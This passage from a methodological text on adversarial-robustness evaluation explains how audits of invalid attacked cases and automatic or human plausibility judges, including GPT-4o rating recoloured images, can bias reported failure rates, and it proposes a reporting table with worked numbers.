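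Few of the studies in the review of attacks on tabular data had the information to make this correction.

Now suppose that the evaluator audits only the 600 failures and finds the same 240 invalid cases. Nobody has checked the 400 cases that the model passed. If the share of invalid cases is also 40% there, 160 of them are invalid, and the rate among valid cases is

360 / (1,000 − 240 − 160) = 360/600 = 60%.

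This is the same as the raw rate, so the apparent improvement to 47.4% came entirely from auditing only the failures. Removing invalid failures lowers the rate and removing invalid passes raises it, so an audit of failures alone can only make a model look more robust. The bias was probably small for the attack by Fazla and colleagues, because nearly every case was a failure.

A pass can be invalid if the right answer changed but the model kept its old answer, and the evaluator marked it correct against the old label. An audit of failures misses all of these invariance-based errors. An impossible task shouldn't pass, so if one does, either the auditor made a mistake or the success predicate is wrong.

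Audits usually cover a sample, which adds uncertainty. If the evaluator checks 100 random failures and finds 40 invalid, the true share is probably between about 30% and 50%. That would mean 180 to 300 invalid failures and, if all the passes are valid, a corrected rate between 42.9% and 51.2%. An evaluator who reports 47.4% should also give that range.

### When the audit is wrong

An audit can also discard real weaknesses. Suppose five judges each independently accept a valid case 95% of the time. If all five have to agree, as they did for plausibility in *EnvTrap*, only 77% of valid cases survive. If three are enough, 99.9% survive. But if each judge wrongly accepts an invalid case 30% of the time, a majority rule admits 16% of invalid cases, while unanimity admits 0.2%. In *EnvTrap*, the program replaces rejected scenes with new ones, so requiring unanimity produces a benchmark of layouts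 that no judge found strange.

A strict standard for appearance can exclude an especially large number of genuine failures. Natural Color Fool (NCF), a recolouring attack in *SCOOTER*, fooled the classifier on 92.2% of the photographs, but people rated its results as the least realistic of the six attacks. An evaluator who discards every image that looks edited would remove most of these failures, even though many may be genuine classifier errors. If a plausibility filter rejected 100 of the 360 valid failures in the worked example and none of the passes, the failure rate would fall from 47.4% to 260/660, or 39.4%.

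Automatic judges are cheaper than human studies, but their errors can mislead an evaluator. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automatic measures of image quality into a ranking, and NCF came first. They also had GPT-4o rate the images on the same scale as the human participants, which would cost at most about $5 per attack, compared with about £215 for a human study. GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs. It gave negative ratings to between 88.7% and 94.7% of the images from four of the attacks, but to 61.4% of the ACA images and only 29.5% of the AdvPP images. Its average rating for AdvPP was 0.50, so it tended to rate those images as real, while people gave them an average of −0.52. An evaluator who relied on GPT-4o would have concluded that AdvPP was much harder to notice than it is.

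An automatic judge that shares the tested model's mistakes can hide that model's errors. If an attack leaves the right answer unchanged but both models treat it as changed, the judge classifies a real failure as a changed task. If this happens in 60 of the 360 valid failures, the corrected rate falls to 300/700, or 42.9%, and the 60 missing errors are ones that more than one model makes. If an edit does change the answer and neither model detects it, the judge counts an invariance-based error as a valid pass.

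For AdvPP, GPT-4o judged whether images looked modified, not what they depicted, so the results don't show that it shares the classifier's mistakes. To test for shared mistakes, an evaluator could have people relabel a random sample of the judge's decisions, including cases where the judge and the tested model agree.

### A way to report the results

The scheme below combines these practices and is not a published standard. It sorts every attacked case by the audit's verdict and by whether the model passed the original test. The numbers are from the worked example, except that the judges now can't decide about 60 cases.

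| Verdict | Model failed | Model passed | How to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 320 | 380 | Use these cases for the main rate |
| Task changed | 150 | 0 | Score again against the new answer |
| Change impossible | 90 | 0 | Count separately, with the reason |
| Undecided | 40 | 20 | Use these cases to give a range |

The range comes from assigning the undecided cases in the two most extreme ways. If the 40 undecided failures are invalid and the 20 undecided passes are valid, the rate is 320/720, or 44.4%. If the failures are valid and the passes are invalid, it is 360/740, or 48.6%. A wide range means the attack often produces ambiguous cases, like the digits whose labels people disagreed on when Tramèr and colleagues had them relabelled.

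When the task has changed, the evaluator can record whether the model gave the new answer, the old one or neither, as *Beyond Appearance Shifts* does. This separates correct adaptation from an invariance-based error, in which the model keeps the old answer, and from failure at both tasks. If the new instruction or scene calls for a refusal, refusing counts as the new answer.

An evaluator may call a change impossible because it couldn't happen, such as a car moving sideways, or because it leaves no way to complete the task. The evaluator should say which they mean and how they know. If the only evidence is that a reference policy failed, they should classify the case as undecided.

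An image can look edited and still have a clear right answer, so plausibility is not one of the verdicts. An evaluator who wants to know whether an attack would get past a human viewer can report plausibility in a separate column.
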